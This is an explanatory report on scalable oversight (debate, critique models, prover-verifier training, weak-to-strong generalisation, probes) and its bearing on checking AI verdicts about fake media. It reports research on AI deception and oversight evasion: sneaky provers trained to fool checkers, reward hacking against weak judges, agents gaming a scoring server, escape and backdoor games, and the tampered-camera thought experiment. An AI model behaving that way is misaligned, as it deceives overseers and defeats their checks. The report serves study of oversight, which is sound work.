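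In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which anyone can confirm by trying "/safedir2". Other trainers preferred critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help to those that people wrote unaided more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported some bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

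*Prover-verifier training* changes the strong system so that it gives answers a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used primary-school maths problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The prover earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

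Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than one trained to give checkable answers, but people found its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

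This training could make a detector of fakes much less accurate. If the developer rewarded the detector only for verdicts that a weaker checker could confirm, it might learn to ignore the invisible traces that made it useful. The training also needs items with known answers, which is a problem for fakes that nobody can label.

### The smallest disputed point in an authenticity case

Whether these methods can help with a verdict depends on what two systems would end up disagreeing about.

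A disagreement about the toy watermark from the first section can be narrowed to a single pixel. Suppose one system gives 2,000 as the sum of the 10,000 results and another gives 300. The first system then gives a subtotal for each half of the square. If its total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second system identifies which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after at most 14 halvings only one pixel is left. The judge then needs only that pixel's brightness, the average grey and one plus or minus from the secret list. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for checking a count of prime numbers that is far too long for the judge to repeat.

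A computer can add 10,000 numbers instantly, so anyone with the list can recompute the score. Halving is useful mainly when the calculation is very large or when the owner wants to keep most of the list secret, because a forger who had the list could remove the mark or add it to genuine pictures.

The owner also has to prove that the list existed before the picture did, for example by giving a copy to a third party. Otherwise they could make up a list to fit the picture. If they wrote a plus for every pixel brighter than average and a minus for every darker one, an unmarked square would score about 80, while a real mark scores about 4.

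An outsider who has a trained classifier can also rerun it and confirm the score, but this doesn't show that the score means "fake". The classifier may have no rule that anyone could state and dispute. The link between a high score and forgery comes from tests on items known to be genuine or fake, so the two systems would argue about those tests. One might argue that only 3 of 10,000 genuine photographs scored this high, and the other might reply that none of the 10,000 had been sent through a messaging app, as this one had.

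| Basis for the verdict | Smallest disputed point | How a judge could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied part of a crowd | Whether the same face appears in two places | Compare the two places |
| The scene contradicts known facts | Whether a building was still standing that day | Look it up |
| A signed record fits the file | Whether the signature is valid | Run the standard check |
| The toy watermark is present | One pixel and its sign on the secret list | Do the arithmetic, using the list |
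| A classifier gives a high score | How often genuine pictures like this one score as high | Test the classifier on known items |

An AI assistant could help a lot in checking a classifier's verdict, for example by finding known photographs with the same compression as the picture in question and running the classifier on them. This would give an error rate for that group of pictures, but it would not prove whether the verdict on the picture in question is correct.

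In the newsroom, the reviewer usually deals with one AI system and decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this arrangement and bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim will pass one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But if the person cannot perceive the signal and has no tool to measure it, looking for it will not catch any false claims, even if they look three times.

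### Trials with human and model judges

Early trials of debate gave mixed results. Two trials used questions about short stories, and only one of those found that debate made judges more accurate. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers who found a benefit attributed it to longer debates, letting the judge ask questions, and hiding the story from the judge entirely.

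*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also concerns judges who could not see the text. It compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate had little or no advantage over letting judges answer directly when the judges were weaker than the debaters but had no text hidden from them.

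Like the judges who could not see the story, a reviewer facing an invisible signal can't examine the evidence directly. The judges could understand a quotation once a debater produced it, but the reviewer still can't check a claim about frequency patterns without the right software.

Newer trials clarify when debate helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main comparison, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

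The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges who simply dropped their first answer and guessed at random would have gone from 41% to 50%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

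Groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they voted and some votes counted for more than others. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, people in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than people in a wrong minority corrected theirs. A newsroom that asks several people about a disputed picture should therefore collect their answers before they talk to each other.

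AI judges benefited less consistently from reading debates. When assigned no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains some of this variation. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when it heard only from the solver.

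In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Neither condition held in the failures, so their effects can't be separated, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the second condition is a serious obstacle for authenticity verdicts, because a reviewer who can't perceive a signal has to take a critic's claims about it on trust.

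Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to a single independent critique, which makes the method easier to try. A newsroom could test such critiques the same way it would test a detector's own explanations, on verdicts it already knows to be right or wrong.

Critics can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. Without a critic, it learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell after a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. But in early runs the critic wrote increasingly long objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150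 words. The length of a technical report on a photograph might sway a human reviewer in the same way.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

An obvious alternative is to show people the AI's answer and let them research it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and experts had written or reworded the questions so that pasting one into a search engine would not turn up the answer.

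For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Participants gave a second estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and then gave a final estimate. About half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

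People with the extra research questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research in total, but copying GPT-4, the model they were checking, every time would have got 75%.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Participants who had the research questions moved just as far towards wrong answers as those who didn't, and less far towards right ones.

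Many participants who found nothing that contradicted the AI's answer took that as confirmation. One, who became more confident in a wrong medical answer, explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another, given a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A fruitless search can justify slightly more confidence in an answer. Suppose people find no evidence against 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Finding nothing then favours the answer by a likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.3, which raises the chance that it is right from, say, 75% to 79%. But across many wrong answers, people's average confidence, measured in log odds as Recchia and colleagues did, should fall, because the contradictions they find should outweigh these small increases. It rose instead, so participants must have either given too much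 weight to finding nothing or misread what they found.

The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also often unhelpful. Experts who looked at the 12 questions it had answered incorrectly thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the mistake. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5, about similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both answers, scored 73%, not clearly different from the model alone.

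These results contrast with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on general-knowledge questions and found that people who exchanged fewer messages with the model did better. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy can look like good oversight. Someone who knows 20% of the answers, and copies a model that is right 75% of the time on the others, gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, beating the model without catching a mistake by checking its reasoning. With invisible watermarks, nobody knows any of the answers, so people using this strategy would just copy the detector.

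The experiment used laypeople, difficult subjects, an old model and simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. An experienced fact-checker who traces the photographer may get much stronger evidence than a layperson reading about surgery. But the pattern is another reason to keep the verdict from whoever does the tracing. Someone who already knows the verdict could first write down what they would expect to find if it were wrong.

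### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

A judge may correctly reject an answer without finding what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of oversight count only whether the decision was right. They assembled solutions to problems in medicine, maths, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on where each flawed solution goes wrong. Researchers can use this collection to test whether a judge or critic finds the real error. One part of it consists of arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program works but a wrong account of its errors.

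The same thing can happen with pictures. Suppose a system labels a photograph fake because of an oddly bent finger. The photograph is fake, but the finger is real and someone pasted in the smoke behind it. An ordinary accuracy test would count the verdict as correct, but the system would also flag genuine photographs of people with bent fingers and miss fake ones with pasted smoke.

A newsroom can check for this problem by editing its own photographs, recording what it changed, and scoring each explanation separately from the verdict. This works for explanations that point to a place or a fact, but not for a classifier that gives only a score, because there is no explanation to assess.

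### When the overseen system is much stronger

Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it. They rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11.

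Oversight can also proceed in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each work 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rates with the best number of stages.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
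|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is even stronger. Debate looks best, but a judge who picked a side at random would also be right half the time.

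The backdoor game is the closest to forgery, since one side hides something and the other looks for it. Stronger models won more often when hiding the backdoor because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

These figures are rough guides at best. The models are now old, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and talking about an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The gap in general ability between a detector and people is also a poor measure of how hard the detector's verdicts are to check, because a small classifier that can't hold a conversation may still pick up traces that no person can see.

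### Arguments too long to check

Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many difficult ones, at least one of which has a false answer. The honest debater may know there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose in debates between people before anyone tried to solve it mathematically.

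For example, a system might argue that a video is genuine because 50 statistics all fall within the normal range. Each statistic would take an expert a week to verify. If one is wrong, an opponent who has to identify which one will probably lose the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. If neither side can find a fault, the estimator wins.

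In the example, the estimator might give each of the 50 statistics a 95% chance of being right. If the argument needs all of them and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the argument holds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is too low. The prover has no reliable way to do that if it has hidden the mistake so well that even it can't find the mistake.

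But the method also rejects some sound arguments. If the estimate had been 99% instead of 95%, the argument about the video would have had a 61% chance of holding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs any three of five independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. It holds 99% of the time if each piece is 90% reliable, and 97% if each is 85% reliable.

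Under this condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. Three of them found and corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability. The result is mathematical, and they report no trial with human judges, but it supports a practical rule for reviewers, which is to distrust a case for authenticity that fails if any one of many technical claims is slightly less certain than stated.

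### True evidence, chosen selectively

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict from accurate statements, the debater may have influenced what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a system that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so honestly while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked it about maintenance. In a newsroom, a system might correctly establish that a protest video is genuine using only frames that show violence, which would leave the editor with a distorted idea of the protest.

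Holland and colleagues prove that a debater in a mathematical model of debate can win while conveying information about a hidden topic. The debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. The debater can move every report slightly in the same direction, within the permitted error, and so convey more and more information about the topic.

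Their partial remedy is to check the average error over many reports as well as each report separately. Random errors tend to cancel out, so an average over 100 reports can reveal a consistent bias a tenth the size of the smallest one a single check would catch. This requires more work from the judge and a reliable way to find out what the reports should have been. No such standard exists for choices such as which frames to show, but an editor can at least ask a second system for the strongest relevant evidence that the first one left out.

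### What companies use in practice

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's account of its code reviews seems to contradict this. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every change OpenAI's staff propose to the company's code. As of October 2025, it also checked more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

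The disagreement is partly about what counts as a protocol. OpenAI's reviewer reads a proposed change, can run the code, and writes comments for a person to consider. This is a form of AI-written critique, and Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title, calls it scalable oversight in practice. The reviewer has no opposing debater and no formal guarantee. Bodkin and colleagues therefore seem right about debate and prover-verifier training, but their statement is too broad if it includes critiques.

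Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment, and they made major changes in its successor. The new tool can search the whole codebase, and they chose to let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one. The figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz recalls rejecting some comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right.

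The same underlying model both writes and reviews much of the code, so it may overlook its own mistakes or learn to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI watches for this by comparing the reviewer's results on human-written and AI-written code. Code authors acted on 53% of comments about human-written code and 46% of those about AI-written code, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But in a separate test on known bugs, when the reviewer had less time to think, its performance fell faster on AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues also report that some people have begun to rely on the AI review to verify code.

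This kind of oversight is easier with code, because a programmer who doubts a critic's comment can run the program, and some of the bugs that everyone missed will later cause visible failures. A newsroom that adds an AI critic to its detector can count how often reviewers change a verdict after reading a critique. But to find out how often the detector and the critic both miss a fake, it has to test them on items it already knows to be real or fake.

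## Training a detector when nobody can label the hard cases

A classifier needs known answers, or *labels*, for training as well as for testing. If people label the items by looking at them, they will mislabel the fakes that fool them, and the classifier may learn their mistakes. The best remedy is to get the labels from another instrument. If none exists, developers can train on easier or imperfect labels and hope that the classifier becomes more accurate than the source of those labels, or they can try to read the answer from the classifier's internal state.

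### An ultrasound label for an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and widely available, but doctors normally use ultrasound to judge how well the heart pumps. Ultrasound lets them measure the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A value of 40% or less is low, and early treatment can keep the condition from getting worse.

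Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a neural network on ECGs from nearly 45,000 patients who had also had an ultrasound. The network received only the ECG, and the ultrasound supplied the label, so no cardiologist had to find a sign of weak pumping in the ECG or even know that there was one. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the patterns that such networks detect as "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters".

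Cardiologists may be able to see some structural heart problems on an ECG. TechTarget reports that EchoNext, a system that looks for a range of these problems, scored 77% on a set of ECGs, compared with 64% for cardiologists. Its developers, quoted in AJMC (2025), say that EchoNext alone also beat cardiologists who had seen its results.

Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a commercial version of the Mayo Clinic's network at four other US institutions. They used records from 13,960 patients who had an ECG and an ultrasound within 30 days. The software caught 84.5% of the patients with a low ejection fraction (its sensitivity) and cleared 83.6% of the others (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, only 30.5% had the condition, compared with 1.6% of those it cleared. The software's maker paid for the study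 but took no part in analysing the data. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled this study with four others, covering 101,875 patients in total, and found similar results, with 86% sensitivity and 79% specificity.

The software rejected 2,040 of the original 16,000 ECGs without giving an answer, mostly because of how the recording machines had filtered the signal. If those count as wrong answers, sensitivity falls to 76.5%. The patients were also not typical of the general public, since all had had an ultrasound and about a quarter had a history of heart failure. If only 2% of the people screened had a low ejection fraction, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct at the same error rates.

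Ultrasound labels are also imperfect. In the original research, patients with a normal ultrasound whom the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop the condition later as patients whom both tests had cleared. Some of the network's apparent false positives may therefore have been early disease that ultrasound could not yet measure.

A doctor who cannot see signs of low ejection fraction in an ECG can still act on the AI's verdict by ordering an ultrasound. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised trials with 37,467 participants. When low ejection fraction was defined by a looser cutoff of about 50%, AI screening led to 36% more new diagnoses (interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. There was no clear increase in referrals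 for ultrasound. The review rates this evidence as high certainty in its text but low in its table. The lower rating seems fairer, because the doctors knew which patients had been screened and the trials defined the outcome differently.

### Labels for fakes that the developer made

For most pictures that circulate online, no separate test, like an ultrasound, can establish the correct label. Developers of media detectors usually make their own fakes, which they can label reliably because they know which program produced each picture.

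Developers can make labeled fakes only with generators they have access to, and the classifier may come to rely on traces that other generators don't leave. Making ten times as many fakes with the same generator would not help, even though every label would be correct. Ding and colleagues add that the traces become less noticeable as generators develop.

The loss in performance on newer generators can be moderate. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors on 33 generators, 14 of which were released after the image collection used to select each detector's final version. The table compares those 14 with the other 19, whose averages were calculated from the published figures.

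| Detector | Average AUC, 19 older generators | Average AUC, 14 newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |

DINO-MAC lost about ten points, SPAI lost nothing, and FOX, the paper's own detector, still scored well above the rest. These detectors did much better than the ready-made ones that Ding and colleagues tested, many of which labelled nearly every new image real. One reason may be that all five detectors in the paper had trained on the same collection, chosen for this study.

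The measure may also explain part of the difference, because AUC does not depend on a cutoff. A detector may still score most new fakes higher than photographs, but if all the scores have dropped, nearly all the new fakes could fall below a cutoff chosen on older fakes. The developer would need labelled examples from the new generators to choose a better cutoff.

Watermarks could help developers label some pictures that people cannot judge by eye. If an image found online carries a SynthID mark, an AI tool probably made or edited it, so a developer could label it accordingly and train a classifier to look for other traces. But the classifier might learn to detect the watermark instead, and would then miss fakes without one. The labels would also cover only generators that add watermarks, and a careful forger would avoid those generators.

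### Using an easier version of the item

Sometimes people or machines can label an item more reliably in one form than in another. An examiner might find signs of editing in a full-quality photograph that would be invisible in a small, compressed copy. The developer can label the full-quality version, compress it, and train the detector on the copy with the same label, because compression does not change whether the photograph is genuine.

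Longer texts help in a similar way because they are easier to classify. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) argues that the boundary between human and AI writing is often ambiguous, which makes the usual labels inexact. Its method trains a supervisor on longer texts. The detector for the harder task is built into the supervisor, so training the supervisor also improves the detector. In experiments, the method improved detection of text from different language models, paraphrased text and text of mixed authorship.

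Quadrupling the number of pixels doubled the toy watermark's expected score, which shows why a longer text is easier to judge. But neither approach labels a fake that looks genuine in every available form.

### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable teacher's labels and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise AI systems that surpass them. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a larger model as the student.

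They first trained the small model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, a newsroom's staff might label 70% of videos correctly. A detector trained on their labels gets 80% right, while the same detector trained on true labels gets 95%. The PGR is then (80 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 40%. A PGR of zero would mean that the detector was no more accurate than the staff, and a PGR of 100% would mean that it was as accurate as if it had been trained on true labels.

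A classifier can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data if their mistakes are hard to learn. If staff mislabel one video in five at random, nothing in the videos predicts the errors, so with enough examples the classifier does best by learning the real difference between genuine and fake videos. But if staff mislabel every fake that has realistic lighting, the classifier can learn to treat realistic lighting as proof that a video is genuine. Fakes that fool people are likely to cause this second kind of mistake, because something in the videos makes them convincing.

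Burns and colleagues also expected a large model to have learned useful concepts already, before the weak labels pointed it towards the task. Their results varied widely:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in ability |
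| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% |

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. When the teacher was much weaker, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned those mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels.

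Burns and colleagues got better results on the language questions by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. This reward could backfire in a detector of fakes, because a detector that confidently calls a new generator's videos genuine would become even more confident, whether or not the staff's labels were right.

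### Later attempts to close the gap

According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on true labels, and confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the new material differs from the training material. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical reasons to use an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and to avoid training the student for too long.

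Collecting more labels from the same teacher may not help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A newsroom might therefore do better to spend its budget tracing a few hundred videos to their source than having staff label thousands more by eye.

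AI agents have found much better training methods, at least for small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. The student, which had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher, had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents reached a PGR of 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, though they hadn't used either to develop it. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

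Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that one of the agents' top methods had no clear benefit when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement of half a percentage point could have been noise. They think the problem may have been how they extracted the model's own preferences rather than a basic flaw in the method.

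The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, which the developer of a detector for fakes would lack on the hardest cases. Some agents exploited the set-up. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers noticed such tricks and disqualified the results. The 97% therefore shows how well a student can learn from weak labels once someone has found the right method, but finding that method took thorough testing against true labels.

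### The diamond and the altered camera picture

A capable model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty of getting at this information. In its main thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The system's internal model of the vault might include the theft, but the people would see nothing wrong.

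People train the system to report whether the diamond is there by asking it about many situations and rewarding the answers that match their own labels, which they base only on the camera picture.

| Situation | Camera picture | True answer | What a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond in place | Present | Present |
| Theft with the camera untouched | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
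| Theft with the picture altered | Diamond in place | Gone | Present |

In the first two situations, the system earns the same reward whether it has learned to report the truth or to predict what a person would believe. In the third, people would mark the true answer wrong. Leaving such cases out of training would avoid penalising honesty, but nobody could tell from the remaining labels which of the two the system had learned.

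A detector trained on fact-checkers' opinions could learn to predict those opinions. It would then do well on pictures that fact-checkers can judge and fail on the ones they misjudge. A test set labelled by the same fact-checkers would not reveal these failures, because the detector's errors would match the errors in the labels.

Burns and colleagues warn that experiments with a small model as the teacher may understate this danger. Future AI systems will probably have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's.

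Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the thought experiment into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements meant to show whether an event happened. Sometimes every measurement is positive because the event happened, and sometimes because something interfered with the measurements. Researchers start with a model that predicts the measurements well and try to use it to tell which positive results are real. The methods Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

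The set-up resembles a newsroom that runs several checks on a video. The video might pass them all because it is genuine, or because a forger prepared for each one. Training a detector only to predict the results of the checks would not reward it for distinguishing a genuine video from such a forgery.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier) on a model's internal activity to recover what the model has computed, instead of relying on its answers.

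*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to decide which replies an expert should label. Chatbot developers often train a model on judgements about which of two replies is better, and a labeller who believes a plausible lie will reward the model for telling it. Having an expert check every reply would cost too much. The researchers trained a probe on a small set of replies marked as truthful or deceptive, then used it to screen the rest. An expert labelled the replies it flagged, and a cheaper, less reliable labeller did the others.

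This worked better with larger models. With the probe set to flag 99% of the deceptive replies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models seem to represent honest and deceptive replies more distinctly, which makes the replies easier for a probe to separate. Even 14% is far more than the 1% of deceptive replies that the probe missed in the training data, so the probe's miss rate on that data was a poor guide to how honest the trained model would be.

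The probe was also much less useful when trained on examples from a different task. The table shows how many honest replies it flagged when set to catch 90% of the deceptive ones.

| Source of the probe's training examples | Honest replies flagged, Llama 70B | Honest replies flagged, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

For every 1,000 honest replies from Llama, the expert would have to check 3 in the first case and up to 140 in the second. With Qwen, the expert would check about half of all honest replies, so the method would save little work. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to improve the probe's training examples before moving to larger models.

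The test was also easier than many real cases, because anyone who read the whole conversation could tell which replies were lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a system reading only the text would have done better than their probes. They want to test probes on cases where the text does not reveal the answer, which would be much closer to the problem of detecting invisible signs of forgery.

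A probe in a fake detector would need labels too. The developer could train it on known fakes, but it might learn what looks fake to people rather than what is fake, and fakes that anyone can spot wouldn't reveal the difference. Probes may still find information that a model's answers leave out, but a newsroom would have to test the probes on fakes that had fooled people until other evidence exposed them.

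Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's researchers are making progress with this approach and that the company already bases some of its working monitors on it. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Reviewers should therefore treat these translations like any other written explanation and rely only on the claims they can test by other means.

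### When training leaves the mistakes that people miss

Human feedback can improve a system while making its remaining mistakes harder to find. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

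A simple calculation shows how this could happen with a detector that starts with 100 wrong verdicts, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training corrects only the errors they catch.

| Round of review | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Second | 26 | 9 | 35% |
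| Third | 17 | about 2 | 14% |

The detector has improved a lot, but reviewers find only two of the 17 wrong verdicts in the third round. Nearly all 17 are subtle, and someone who sees only the two that reviewers found could easily conclude that the detector is almost perfect. The example assumes that training creates no new mistakes. If training also rewards the detector for persuasive wrong answers, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for research agents, the number of subtle mistakes could rise.

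Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why people may miss an AI agent's mistakes, even when the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. The mistakes may be unlike those that people make, or depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents with the same training may also make correlated errors.

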